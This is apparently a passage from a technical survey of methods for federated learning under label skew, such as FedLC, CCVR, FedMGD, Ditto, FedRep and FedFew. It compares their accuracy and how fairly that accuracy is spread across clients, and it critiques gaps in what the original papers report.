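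The exponent of −1/4 comes from a bound on the test error. For two classes, the bound is $1/(d_1\sqrt{n_1}) + 1/(d_2\sqrt{n_2})$, where $d_c$ is the margin by which the right class outscores the other. If the two margins have a fixed sum, the bound is lowest when each is proportional to $n_c^{-1/4}$. The paper also derives a simpler correction, in which the handicaps of two classes differ by the logarithm of their frequency ratio.

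For example, suppose a client has 90 examples of class A and 10 of class B, and its model gives both classes the same score on every image. At τ = 1, the handicaps are 0.325 for A and 0.562 for B. On each example, training raises the right class's score with a strength of 1 minus that class's probability. The last two rows of the table show the sum of these strengths over each class's examples.

| | Ordinary loss | FedLC, τ = 1 | Log-frequency version |
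|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in handicap | 0 | 0.238 | 2.197 |
| Loss on an example of A | 0.693 | 0.581 | 0.105 |
| Loss on an example of B | 0.693 | 0.819 | 2.303 |
| Total push towards A | 45 | 39.7 | 9 |
| Total push towards B | 5 | 5.6 | 9 |

The log-frequency version balances the two classes exactly. FedLC would need τ ≈ 9.2 to do the same for this client. That value would be too low for a client with 9,000 examples of one class and 1,000 of the other, because FedLC's handicaps shrink as the counts grow, even if the proportions stay the same.

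On CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, FedLC raised accuracy from FedAvg's 37.6% to 54.6% at α = 0.05, and from 60.2% to 73.0% at α = 0.5. Some of the gain probably comes from faster training. In another experiment at α = 0.5, FedLC led by 16 points when clients went through their data once per round, but by only 1.4 points when they did so 20 times. The paper does not report how much accuracy varied between clients.

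### Classes that a client lacks

If a client has no examples of a class, the handicap is infinite and the class drops out of the loss, so local training does nothing to preserve the model's ability to recognise it. If a client has only one class, its loss is zero whatever the model predicts, so it learns nothing.

Guo and colleagues blame absent classes for FedLC's poor results in their tests with ten clients. At α = 0.05, FedLC reached 57.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 85.6% on MNIST, compared with 62.9% and 94.8% for FedAvg. But absent classes can't be the whole explanation, because FedLC beat FedAvg by 55.1% to 44.6% when each client had just two shards of CIFAR-10 and so lacked most classes.

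Guo and colleagues' method, FedVLS, adds two terms to the calibrated loss. The first makes the client's copy match the old global model's relative probabilities for the absent classes, using the client's own images. (The formula in the paper has the wrong sign and would push the two models' probabilities apart.) The second penalises high scores for wrong classes, especially common ones. On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.05, the first term alone raised accuracy from 57.3% to 71.5%, the second alone to 70.3%, and both together to 75.7%. Guo and colleagues tested only the global model on a shared test set and left fairness to future work.

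FedCC is designed for the extreme case in which each client has only one class. It trains each client to separate its own class from everything unknown. Models trained with FedCC scored the correct class above the highest-scoring wrong class on average, while those trained with the best competing method did not. The FedCC paper averages this result over test examples and does not report it for each client.

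### Retraining the output layer on synthetic features

CCVR (classifier calibration with virtual representations), the method of Luo and colleagues, corrects the output layer after federated training has finished:

1. The server sends out the trained model without its output layer.
2. Each client runs its images through the model and calculates the mean $\mu_{c,k}$ and covariance $\Sigma_{c,k}$ of the features for each class.
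3. The server combines these into one mean and one covariance per class.
4. It draws synthetic feature vectors for each class from a normal distribution with that mean and covariance, then retrains the output layer on them.

With $N_{c,k}$ examples of class *c* at client *k*, and $N_c$ overall, the combined values are

$$\mu_c=\sum_k\frac{N_{c,k}}{N_c}\mu_{c,k}$$

$$\Sigma_c=\frac{\sum_k (N_{c,k}-1)\Sigma_{c,k}+\sum_k N_{c,k}\,\mu_{c,k}\mu_{c,k}^{T}-N_c\,\mu_c\mu_c^{T}}{N_c-1}$$

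These are exactly the values the server would get from the pooled features. The approximation lies in treating each class's features as normally distributed.

The table compares CCVR with retraining on the real pooled data, which sets a practical upper limit.

| Dataset | α | FedAvg | With CCVR | With real pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 68.6% | 71.0% | 72.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 52.3% | 55.0% | 57.5% |
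| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 66.3% | 66.6% | 66.8% |
| CINIC-10 | 0.5 | 60.2% | 70.0% | 73.5% |

CCVR achieved at least half of the possible gain in each case. On CINIC-10, a larger dataset that mixes CIFAR-10 with ImageNet images, some classes were easy to separate by their features, but the output layer still confused them. On CIFAR-100, Luo and colleagues attribute the small gain to features that separate the classes poorly, which a new output layer cannot fix. They too report only accuracy on a common test set, so it is unknown how much CCVR narrows the gap between clients.

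### Generating images from the global distribution

FedMGD, by Sheng and colleagues, generates whole images. In its first stage, the server trains a generator that produces an image for a requested class. Each client has a discriminator, which judges whether an image looks real, and a classifier. Client *i* scores a generated image $\hat x$ with requested class $\hat y$ as

$$S_i = D_i(\hat x) - \mathcal{L}\big(C_i(\hat x),\hat y\big)$$

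where $D_i$ is the discriminator's output and $\mathcal{L}$ is the classifier's loss. The generator learns from the client with the highest score. Averaging the scores would penalise good images of a rare class, because most clients have never seen that class and would reject them.

In the second stage, the clients train a classifier with FedAvg, and the server trains the averaged model further on generated images. The server requests the same number of images for every class but keeps only those that the global model already assigns to the requested class. If the model never predicts a class, the server discards every image requested for that class, so this stage cannot directly repair a recall of zero.

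Sheng and colleagues measured the standard deviation of accuracy across clients' local test sets. The accuracies below come from a common test set with five clients. The paper doesn't specify whether the standard deviations are for five clients or ten.

| Dataset | α | Accuracy, FedAvg | Accuracy, FedMGD | Deviation, FedAvg | Lowest deviation of five other methods | Deviation, FedMGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
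| EMNIST | 0.01 | 86.6% | 89.0% | 5.3 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| EMNIST | 0.1 | 90.9% | 91.5% | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.01 | 68.4% | 84.0% | 35.4 | 23.9 | 11.4 |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 73.1% | 84.1% | 39.3 | 13.8 | 10.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 46.7% | 62.6% | 27.8 | 18.6 | 7.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 65.8% | 69.3% | 13.7 | 13.7 | 7.2 |

FedMGD had the smallest deviation in 10 of 12 settings, but on EMNIST at α = 0.1 it had the largest of the six methods. At α = 0.01, each client has only a small share of the classes, so the large reductions in deviation suggest that class recalls became much more equal. Mean accuracy also rose, so the reductions probably did not come from simply lowering the highest accuracies. However, the paper does not report the lowest client accuracy or how much the deviations vary between runs.

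*Towards Fair Federated Learning with Zero-Shot Data Augmentation* (2021) also uses synthetic data, generated from the statistics of the shared models at either the server or the clients. It reports better accuracy and fairness than common baselines.

### Prototypes for imbalanced clients

Other methods act on the features during training. A prototype is the average feature vector of a class. The server combines the clients' prototypes into global ones, and each client then trains its model to place an image's features $z$ close to the prototype of its class and far from the others:

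$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(z,p_y)/\tau}}{\sum_c e^{\mathrm{sim}(z,p_c)/\tau}}$$

Here $p_c$ is the global prototype of class *c*, sim is cosine similarity, and τ controls how sharply the loss separates the classes.

*Breaking the Prototype Bias Loop* (Wu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) points out that errors in prototypes can sustain themselves. A prototype averaged from ten examples has about nine times the expected squared error of one averaged from 90. Once an inaccurate prototype distorts the global prototype, clients train towards the distorted target and return similarly distorted prototypes in the next round.

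CAFedCL, a method by Wu and colleagues, gives each client a confidence score for each class. The score combines the amount of data, the model's uncertainty on validation examples and, if the client generates extra images of rare classes, how realistic those images look. The server weights prototypes by these scores. It weights the clients' models by their average confidence over all classes, which could give too little weight to clients that specialize in a few classes. A client with a confidence of 0.9 on two of ten classes and zero on the rest averages 0.18, while a client with 0.5 on every class averages 0.5. CAFedCL clips and rescales the scores, which may reduce this effect.

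Each cell in the next table gives mean accuracy in percent, followed by the standard deviation across clients in percentage points. FedTGP is another prototype method.

| Setting | FedAvg | FedLC | FedTGP | CAFedCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.05 | 52.5 / 12.2 | 67.3 / 7.3 | 67.1 / 7.0 | 70.2 / 5.2 |
| α = 0.1, CIFAR-10 | 60.3 / 12.0 | 78.5 / 7.1 | 89.2 / 7.0 | 91.2 / 4.9 |
| α = 1 | 86.7 / 6.2 | 91.9 / 5.0 | 92.6 / 4.3 | 94.0 / 4.1 |
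| 10 classes per client | 20.9 / 7.1 | 55.1 / 5.2 | 64.2 / 4.7 | 65.9 / 2.6 |
| 50 classes per client | 29.7 / 2.6 | 34.7 / 3.3 | 36.4 / 2.8 | 39.2 / 2.5 |
| 50 clients | 56.7 / 12.9 | 75.3 / 7.6 | 83.8 / 8.2 | 85.2 / 5.9 |
| 100 clients | 54.1 / 13.7 | 73.1 / 8.5 | 82.0 / 8.9 | 83.6 / 6.4 |

CAFedCL had the highest mean and the smallest deviation in all 14 settings tested, including these seven. The results also include FedLC's deviation, which the FedLC paper does not report. FedLC reduced the deviation in most settings but increased it slightly with 50 classes per client, and on CIFAR-100 at α = 0.1 (from 4.1 to 4.7 points).

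Wu and colleagues describe these deviations as variation over five runs in the table captions but as variation between clients in the text, so it is unclear which they measure. They also say that they used each dataset's complete test set, on which a single global model would have the same accuracy for every client. But CAFedCL's accuracy fell from 65.9% to 39.2% when clients had 50 classes instead of 10, which suggests that clients tested their own models on their own classes. If so, the results are weak evidence of how evenly one global model would perform across clients.

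In the ablations, replacing confidence weighting with plain averaging lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 91.2% to 83.1%, but using only the validation part of the score lowered it to 67.7%, so a poor confidence score can be worse than none. The printed formula for the penalty meant to keep the classes apart depends only on the global prototypes, which stay fixed during local training, so that penalty could not affect the training. But removing the penalty lowered accuracy to 87.7%, so the code probably does something different.

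### Evidence on class recall and client accuracy together

None of these studies reports both the recall on each class and the accuracy of each client, which together would show directly whether correcting recalls narrows the accuracy gap between clients. Two studies of client selection come close to reporting the recall on each class.

In Citir and colleagues' method, the server repeatedly picks clients with many images of the class that is scarcest in the round so far. On CIFAR-100, recall on the ten worst classes averaged 15.3%, compared with 6.8% and 3.5% for two other methods. These results come from a single run, and the method also processes more training data in the same time, so class balance may not explain the whole gain.

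*VARS-FL* (2026) favours clients whose updates improve validation loss. In a network attack recognition task, it raised recall by 6 to 52 points on all six classes where FedAvg's recall was below 50%. Oort, an older selection method, reached 84% recall on one of the difficult classes but zero on backdoor attacks. A client whose data was mainly backdoor attacks would have had a nearly useless model under Oort.

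*Federated Transfer Learning for Medical Image Classification under Mixed Skew* tested a client-side correction that lets each hospital scale and shift its class scores to suit its own class mix. The paper reports each hospital's balanced accuracy but not the class recalls behind it. Adding the correction to a partly retrained network lowered the standard deviation of balanced accuracy between clients from about 13 to 12 points, but adding it to the paper's main method raised the deviation from about 10 to 13 points. Neither effect is reliable, because most of the change came from the smallest client, whose results varied by more than ten points between runs. Such a correction can also easily learn to favour a client's common classes, which does not raise balanced accuracy.

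### When correcting classes cannot help

If examples of a class look different at two hospitals, the model's recall on that class can differ between them, and raising overall recall on the class may not close the gap. CCVR would also fit one normal distribution to both hospitals' features for that class, which may not describe either hospital's features well.

Calibration can't supply missing information either. A class with ten examples in the whole federation gives a generator little to learn from, and a larger margin may only make the model memorise those ten. FedLC bases its corrections on how common a class is, not on how hard it is to classify. If a client has equal numbers of cats, dogs and ships, FedLC makes no correction, even if the model often confuses cats with dogs.

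When clients label the same inputs by different rules, no shared model can be fully accurate for all of them. Suppose two clinics see the same kinds of images but label 20% of them differently. The model must be wrong for at least one clinic on each of those images, so the two error rates add up to at least 20 percentage points. Class correction can shift these errors from one clinic to the other, but it can't bring the total below that minimum.

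### What clients reveal about their classes

The methods also differ in what the server learns about each client's data.

| Method | What clients send besides their models |
|---|---|
| FedLC, FedVLS | Nothing, because class counts stay on the client |
| CCVR | Mean, covariance and number of examples for each class, once |
| FedMGD | Scores and training signals for generated images |
| CAFedCL | Prototypes and confidence scores for each class, every round |
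| Citir and colleagues' selection method | Number of examples of each class, before training |

CCVR's printed algorithm has clients send only means and covariances, but the server's formulas also need the class counts. If a client has one example of a class, the mean it sends is that example's feature vector. The formulas need only totals over all clients, so secure aggregation could provide them without revealing any one client's contribution.

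Sheng and colleagues criticise an earlier method for requiring clients to upload label counts, and FedMGD does not require this. However, a client's scores still give some indication of which classes it has, and a generator that learns a rare class from one client may produce images much like that client's own.

Keeping the counts on the client does not fully hide them. *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* (Ukaye, Tastan et al., 2026) probes each client's model update to estimate how well the client has learned each class, with no additional data exchange. It then gives more weight to clients that have learned under-represented classes. A curious server could use the same technique to infer which classes a client has, even under FedLC, unless secure aggregation hides the individual updates.

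## Giving each client its own model

Reweighting clients, resolving conflicts and correcting class bias all leave every client with the same model. Personalisation lets each client have a different model, so recall on a class can differ between clients. Each model can then trade recall on its client's rare classes for higher recall on the common ones.

Suppose a global model recognises 80% of cats and 80% of ships. A client whose data are 90% cats and 10% ships gets 80% accuracy. A personal model that recognises 97% of cats and 40% of ships would raise the client's accuracy to 91.3%, although it would miss most ships.

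Under pure label skew, Bayes' rule gives the best possible personal model. Let $q_c(x)$ be the probability of class *c* for image *x* according to an ideal model of the pooled data, $p_c$ the class's share of those data, and $\pi_{kc}$ its share at client *k*. The client's ideal probabilities are then

$$q_{kc}(x) \propto q_c(x)\,\frac{\pi_{kc}}{p_c}$$

If the pooled data are half cats and half ships, and the ideal model gives an image a 40% chance of being a cat, the client above should raise that to 86%. The client needs only its own class proportions to make this adjustment.

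Personal models can narrow or widen the accuracy gap between clients. A client with a single class can reach 100% by always predicting that class, however badly the global model recognises it, so clients with low-recall classes may gain the most. But a client with an even mix of classes gains nothing from adjusting predictions to its label mix. If a global model had 70% recall on every class, every client would start at 70% accuracy, and personal models would spread them between 70% and 100%.

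### Fine-tuning and Ditto

The simplest method is local fine-tuning, in which each client trains the finished global model further on its own data. With too few training steps, the client's model keeps the global model's weaknesses, but with too many, a small client's model memorises its few examples.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, replace the number of steps with an explicit penalty. Client *k* trains a personal model $v_k$ to minimise

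$$F_k(v_k) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert v_k - w\rVert^2$$

where $F_k$ is the client's loss and $w$ is the global model. At λ = 0, the client trains alone. As λ grows, the personal model approaches the global one. In each round, a participating client trains a copy of the global model as in FedAvg, then updates its personal model separately and keeps it. The global model never depends on the personal ones.

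The best λ depends on how much data the client has. Li and colleagues work this out for a simple problem in which each client estimates one number. If single examples vary around a client's true value with variance σ², and true values vary between clients with variance τ², the best setting without malicious clients is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\sigma^2}{n\tau^2}$$

for a client with *n* examples. The personal estimate is then a weighted average of the client's own mean and the global value, with a weight of 1/(1 + λ) on its own mean. If σ² is 100 times τ², a client with 10 examples should use λ = 10 and give its own data 9% of the weight. A client with 1,000 examples should use λ = 0.1 and give its own data 91%. A shared λ of 1 would be too loose for the small client and too tight for the large one.

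In the original experiments, clients chose λ using their own validation data, but those with fewer than four validation examples used a fixed value. For runs without malicious clients, the table gives mean client accuracy in per cent, followed by the standard deviation across clients in percentage points.

| Dataset | Trained alone | FedAvg | TERM, *t* = 1 | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.6 / 10 | 91.1 / 8 | 90.9 / 7 | 94.3 / 6 |
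| FEMNIST | 62.8 / 15 | 80.4 / 11 | 80.9 / 11 | 83.4 / 9 |

Ditto had a higher mean accuracy than TERM and a smaller spread between clients. It was also more accurate when half the clients on FEMNIST had wrong labels, with the honest clients averaging 76.2% under Ditto, 72.7% under FedAvg and 56.2% under TERM. In a separate comparison on clean FEMNIST data, plain fine-tuning did nearly as well as Ditto. Its mean was 81.5% with a standard deviation of 9 points, while Ditto's was 83.6% with a standard deviation of 10 points.

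### When every client gains and the Gini coefficient rises

In the one-number problem, personalisation can also increase inequality without hurting any client. If the global value is accurate and each client uses its best λ, personalisation removes a fraction *n*/(*n* + 100) of the expected squared error for a client with *n* examples. That is 9% for the client with 10 examples and 91% for the one with 1,000.

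The following invented accuracies have the same pattern, with a gain of about 30*n*/(*n* + 500) points. The last column is for a fairer global model that gives every client 66% accuracy.

| | Examples | Global model | Personal models | Fairer global model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 50 | 60 | 63 | 66 |
| Client 2 | 200 | 62 | 71 | 66 |
| Client 3 | 1,000 | 64 | 84 | 66 |
| Client 4 | 5,000 | 66 | 93 | 66 |
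| Mean | | 63.0 | 77.8 | 66.0 |
| Standard deviation | | 2.2 | 11.6 | 0 |
| Gini, *n*² version | | 0.020 | 0.083 | 0 |

Personalisation raises every client's accuracy but quadruples the Gini coefficient. Rejecting the personal models because of the higher coefficient would leave all four clients with less accurate models than they could have. A stronger objection is that client 1 would get 66% accuracy from the fairer global model and only 63% from its own.

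### Shared features with a private output layer

Since label skew biases the output layer most directly, several methods personalise only that layer. FedRep, which Collins, Hassani and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Exploiting Shared Representations for Personalized Federated Learning*, trains the two parts of the network in turn:

1. The server sends out the shared layers that extract features.
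2. Each client freezes these layers and trains its own output layer, for ten passes through its data in the experiments.
3. It then freezes the output layer and trains the shared layers for one to five passes.
4. It returns only the shared layers, which the server averages with equal weights.

A client can train its output layer for a long time without pulling the shared layers towards its own classes. For a linear version, Collins and colleagues prove that sharing features greatly reduces the number of examples each client needs. However, their proof assumes that clients have similar inputs which relate to the outputs in different ways, so it does not cover label skew.

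The experiments with CIFAR images do involve label skew. The table gives mean accuracy, in per cent, on clients' own test data. Fine-tuning here means retraining only the output layer of the finished FedAvg model.

| Dataset | Classes per client | Training images per client | Alone | FedAvg | Fine-tuned | Ditto | FedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 500 | 89.8 | 42.7 | 87.7 | 85.4 | 87.7 |
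| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 500 | 70.7 | 51.8 | 73.7 | 70.3 | 75.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 50 | 78.3 | 44.3 | 82.0 | 80.4 | 83.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 500 | 75.3 | 23.9 | 79.3 | 78.9 | 79.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 500 | 41.3 | 32.0 | 55.4 | 56.3 | 56.1 |

When each client had two classes and 500 images, training alone gave the highest accuracy. FedAvg reached 42.7%, below the 50% a client could get by always predicting one of its two classes. FedRep beat training alone when clients had more classes or fewer images, but it never beat fine-tuning by more than two points. The paper does not report how accuracy varied between clients.

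#### pFedKDH

*pFedKDH*, from September 2026, adds a teacher to this design. As *Personalized Federated Learning through Global Knowledge Distillation and Local Head Adaptation* describes, the server averages the shared layers and then trains a global output layer on 5,000 labelled images of its own. Each client trains its shared layers and private output layer together, on the loss

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}} + \lambda T^2\,\mathrm{KL}(q_g\,\|\,q_k) + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta_k-\theta_g\rVert^2$$

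The middle term penalises differences between the client's predicted probabilities $q_k$ and the teacher's, $q_g$, both smoothed with a temperature *T*. The last term keeps the client's shared layers $\theta_k$ near the global ones.

The experiments had 20 clients, half of which trained in each round. In the table, "extra training" means clients retrained their output layers before the test. FedPer, an older method, trains the shared layers and the private output layer at the same time. In FedALA, each client learns how much of the global model to mix into its own.

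| Method | CIFAR-10, α = 0.05 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | CIFAR-100, α = 0.05 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditto | 86.1 | 82.3 | 68.8 | 57.0 | 50.9 | 40.2 |
| FedRep | 89.2 | 86.5 | 70.4 | 60.7 | 54.0 | 36.6 |
| FedPer | 90.5 | 87.2 | 75.5 | 67.5 | 60.0 | 42.4 |
| FedALA | 88.6 | 87.9 | 74.7 | 67.5 | 60.9 | 49.6 |
| pFedKDH | 91.1 | 85.8 | 74.3 | 67.4 | 60.2 | 41.4 |
| pFedKDH, extra training | 92.3 | 88.4 | 76.4 | 68.5 | 60.5 | 42.0 |

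Without the extra training, pFedKDH did worse than FedPer on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1 and 0.5, so much of its lead comes from a step that most of the other methods did not include. It also uses 5,000 images on the server, about twice as many as the average client holds.

As in the clustering results, stronger skew makes the task easier. On CIFAR-10, always predicting a client's most common class would give an average accuracy of at least 70% at α = 0.05, but this lower bound drops to 25% at α = 0.5. The gain over FedAvg shrinks accordingly, from about 38 points at α = 0.05 to 9 at α = 0.5. On CIFAR-100 at α = 0.5, FedAvg's accuracy of 43.8% was higher than that of every other method in the table except FedALA.

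These results don't show how much accuracy varies between pFedKDH's clients. The paper stresses the method's low standard deviations, such as 0.14 points on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.05, but these measure variation between repetitions of the experiment. It doesn't report the spread of accuracy across clients or the lowest client accuracy.

### One model for each group of clients

Clustering is a compromise between one global model and a model for every client. In the method of Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues, clients send their class counts to the server, which measures how far each client's class shares $\pi_{kc}$ are from the pooled shares $p_c$:

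$$\mathrm{PSI}_k = \sum_c (p_c-\pi_{kc})\ln\frac{p_c}{\pi_{kc}}$$

The server groups clients by this total and its separate terms, then trains a model for each group with FedAvg. As printed, the formula gives infinity for a client that lacks a class, so an implementation has to replace zero shares with small positive ones. A surplus and a shortage of a class can produce the same term. If a class makes up 10% of the pooled data, a client with 30% of it and a client with 0.9% both get a term of 0.22.

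Grouping works very well when the groups are clean, as in the CIFAR-10 split that left each client with little more than one class. There, the standard deviation of accuracy across clients was 6 points, compared with 13 for FedAvg, whose mean client accuracy was only 11%. At α = 0.05, grouping had a mean of 67% and a standard deviation of 35 points, compared with 20% and 24 points for FedAvg, and 48% and 18 points for HACCS, which selects training clients by class mix. The standard deviation cannot exceed 47 points when the mean is 67%, so at 35 points some clients must have had models that were almost useless to them.

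FedFew, published in March 2026, does not fix the groups in advance. Guo and colleagues keep three shared models and aim to lower the highest client loss, counting each client's loss under the model that suits it best. In each round, every client trains all three models and reports its losses. If $L_{ik}$ is client *i*'s loss under model *k*, the server gives that client's update a weight of $\alpha_i w_{ik}$, where

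$$w_{ik} = \frac{e^{-L_{ik}/\mu}}{S_i},\qquad \alpha_i = \frac{1/S_i}{\sum_j 1/S_j},\qquad S_i=\sum_k e^{-L_{ik}/\mu}$$

The factor $w_{ik}$ gives more weight to models that suit the client, and $\alpha_i$ gives more weight to clients that no model suits. After training, each client keeps the model with the lowest loss on its own data.

The implementation works against this aim by first multiplying each loss by the client's share of all the data. Suppose one client has 2% of the data and a loss of 1.0 under all three models, while another has 10% of the data and a loss of 0.5 under all three. The scaled losses are 0.02 and 0.05, so at μ = 0.01 the second client's $\alpha_i$ is 20 times the first's, even though its original loss is lower.

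The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy across clients at α = 0.5. All clients took part in every round. IFCA also keeps three models but assigns each client to only one per round.

| Dataset | Clients | FedAvg | IFCA | Ditto | FedRep | FedFew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 61.3 / 8.6 | 73.4 / 12.0 | 85.7 / 11.8 | 86.9 / 10.8 | 88.3 / 9.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 31.1 / 4.2 | 29.8 / 3.8 | 44.9 / 5.2 | 46.5 / 4.5 | 53.7 / 4.8 |
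| Tiny ImageNet | 10 | 13.5 / 1.6 | 15.2 / 1.9 | 23.5 / 2.7 | 27.2 / 2.8 | 30.3 / 3.1 |
| AG News | 20 | 88.9 / 7.2 | 90.6 / 11.8 | 94.1 / 7.7 | 94.7 / 12.7 | 96.1 / 4.8 |

On the three image datasets, the standard deviation of client accuracy was larger in percentage points with FedFew than with FedAvg, but smaller relative to the mean. AG News was the only dataset where it was smaller by both measures. On Kvasir, clients training alone averaged 92.2% accuracy, close to FedFew's 92.8%. The lowest client accuracy was 80.5% with training alone and 83.9% with FedFew.

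Having several models probably doesn't explain these gains. On CIFAR-10, FedFew did best with one model, averaging 91.3% accuracy when clients are weighted by size, compared with 61.2% for FedAvg. A single global model is unlikely to reach 91.3%, since even the deeper network trained on pooled data in the clustering experiments reached only 84%. Most likely, clients fine-tuned their copies of the model before testing them, in which case fine-tuning accounts for part of FedFew's lead over FedAvg.

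### Six skin-lesion clinics

FedISIC provides a test on real clinics, whose images differ in appearance as well as in class mix. *Federated Transfer Learning for Medical Image Classification under Mixed Skew* (November 2026) starts from a network pretrained on ordinary photographs. Its method, PAFP, inserts small private modules before the layers that the clinics train together. Each module rescales a clinic's features so that their means and variances approach an average over all clinics. In the variant PAFP-alt, the clinics train their private modules every tenth round and the shared layers in the other rounds.

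The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. The federated columns show each clinic's model after local training.

| Client | Images | Alone | FedAvg | Ditto | PAFP-alt | PAFP-alt minus alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,413 | 80.2 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 76.5 | −3.6 |
| 2 | 3,954 | 75.5 | 55.9 | 51.4 | 71.9 | −3.6 |
| 3 | 3,359 | 70.7 | 67.1 | 65.1 | 64.4 | −6.3 |
| 4 | 2,258 | 70.2 | 57.5 | 61.2 | 66.2 | −4.0 |
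| 5 | 814 | 64.2 | 23.6 | 30.8 | 63.6 | −0.6 |
| 6 | 437 | 35.7 | 55.6 | 45.6 | 62.6 | +26.9 |

PAFP-alt had the highest average accuracy across clinics, 67.5%, and the smallest spread. The standard deviations, calculated from the published variances, were 5.9 percentage points for PAFP-alt, 14.7 when each clinic trained alone and 17.6 for FedAvg. The paper concludes that accuracy became both higher and more even across clinics, which is true compared with the other federated methods.

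Compared with training alone, which is also EAGLE's baseline, the largest clinic gained nothing from FedAvg and lost 3.6 points under PAFP-alt. Five of the six clinics would have done better alone, by 3.6 points on average, while the smallest gained 27 points. The Gini coefficient of the averaged accuracies (*n*² version) fell from 0.108 to 0.040, partly because the worst-served clinic improved and partly because the others got worse. An evaluator who wants to raise the lowest accuracy would still choose PAFP-alt, but five clinics would have a reason to leave.

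The gain at the smallest clinic is also fragile. Its accuracy was 51.7% when private modules trained every second round instead of every tenth, and 36.7% when they trained every fiftieth round. If a fifth of its 437 images are used for testing, several classes have only one or two test images, too few to measure balanced accuracy reliably.

### Where personal models fail

A client may have too little data to fit an output layer. With 128 features and ten classes, that layer has 1,290 parameters, whereas the ideal correction for pure label skew needs only ten class proportions. *FIRMA* (Hedjam, 2026) tested FedRep on a small set of digits with fewer than 300 training images per client. At α = 0.1, FedRep's accuracy was 22.8%, compared with 94.0% for FedAvg. On the full MNIST dataset, FedRep reached 62.5%, but the number of rounds also differed between the two datasets. The study's test data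 are also unclear, which makes these accuracies hard to interpret, as it does FedRep's Gini coefficients.

Small clients do not always fail, though. In Collins and colleagues' experiments, FedRep beat training alone by five points with 50 images per client, but each client only had to tell two classes apart. A client with few examples of many classes is more likely to fail, and should stay close to the global model or adjust only its class proportions.

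Personal models can also become outdated. If the client with 90% cats later sees 90% ships, its personal model's accuracy falls from 91.3% to 45.7%, while the global model's stays at 80%. The personal model is better only while cats make up more than about 70% of the data. Li and colleagues split each client's data at random into training and test sets, so the class mix differed only by chance and their results cannot show this failure. FedRep's low accuracy on balanced test data, described earlier, suggests how severe it could be. Clients that use Ditto or fine-tuning can go back to the global model, but FedRep clients cannot because FedRep has no global output layer.

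New clients have a similar problem. They can use a global model immediately, but FedRep needs labelled examples before it can make predictions for them. Collins and colleagues trained on handwritten letters, then gave new clients 500 labelled digits each to fit an output layer. FedRep's features worked better than those of the other methods tested, but 500 labels is a lot to ask of someone with a new phone. With FedFew, a new client only has to choose among three finished models. Even this choice is unreliable with 20 labelled examples, because an accuracy of 80% then has a standard error of 9 percentage points.

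A phone that rarely takes part in training is almost like a new client. Its private output layer fits an old version of the shared features, so the phone should retrain that layer before using the final model.

### When personalisation beats a fairer global model

Few studies directly compare personalized models with global methods designed for fairness. Li and colleagues compared Ditto with TERM, but the studies of FedRep, FedFew, pFedKDH and PAFP included no such global method. Beating FedAvg is a much easier test, especially when FedAvg does worse than always predicting one class.

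Personalisation is easiest to justify when clients label the same inputs by different rules, because no shared model can fit them all. Under pure label skew, its value depends on how strong the skew is and how much data each client has. Personal models gain little when clients have similar class mixes, as in the CIFAR-100 results at α = 0.5. A client with plenty of data from very few classes may do better by training alone than by personalising. Personalisation is most useful between these extremes, when the global model fits a client badly and the client has enough data to adapt that model but too little to train a good one alone.

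For a personal model to be the better choice, the client's future data must also resemble its past data, and mistakes on rare classes must be tolerable. A hospital that joined a federation to detect diseases it seldom sees should prefer a global model with better recall on those diseases, even if a personal model has higher accuracy on its usual patients. An evaluator who wants to help the worst-served client should also prefer the global model if that client has too little data to adapt a model.

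Fairness methods and personalisation can often be combined. Ditto works with any global model, so the server can train one with a fairness method and let clients personalise it. Each client can then keep the global or personalised model, whichever does better on its validation data. Clients with too few examples to tell can keep the global model.
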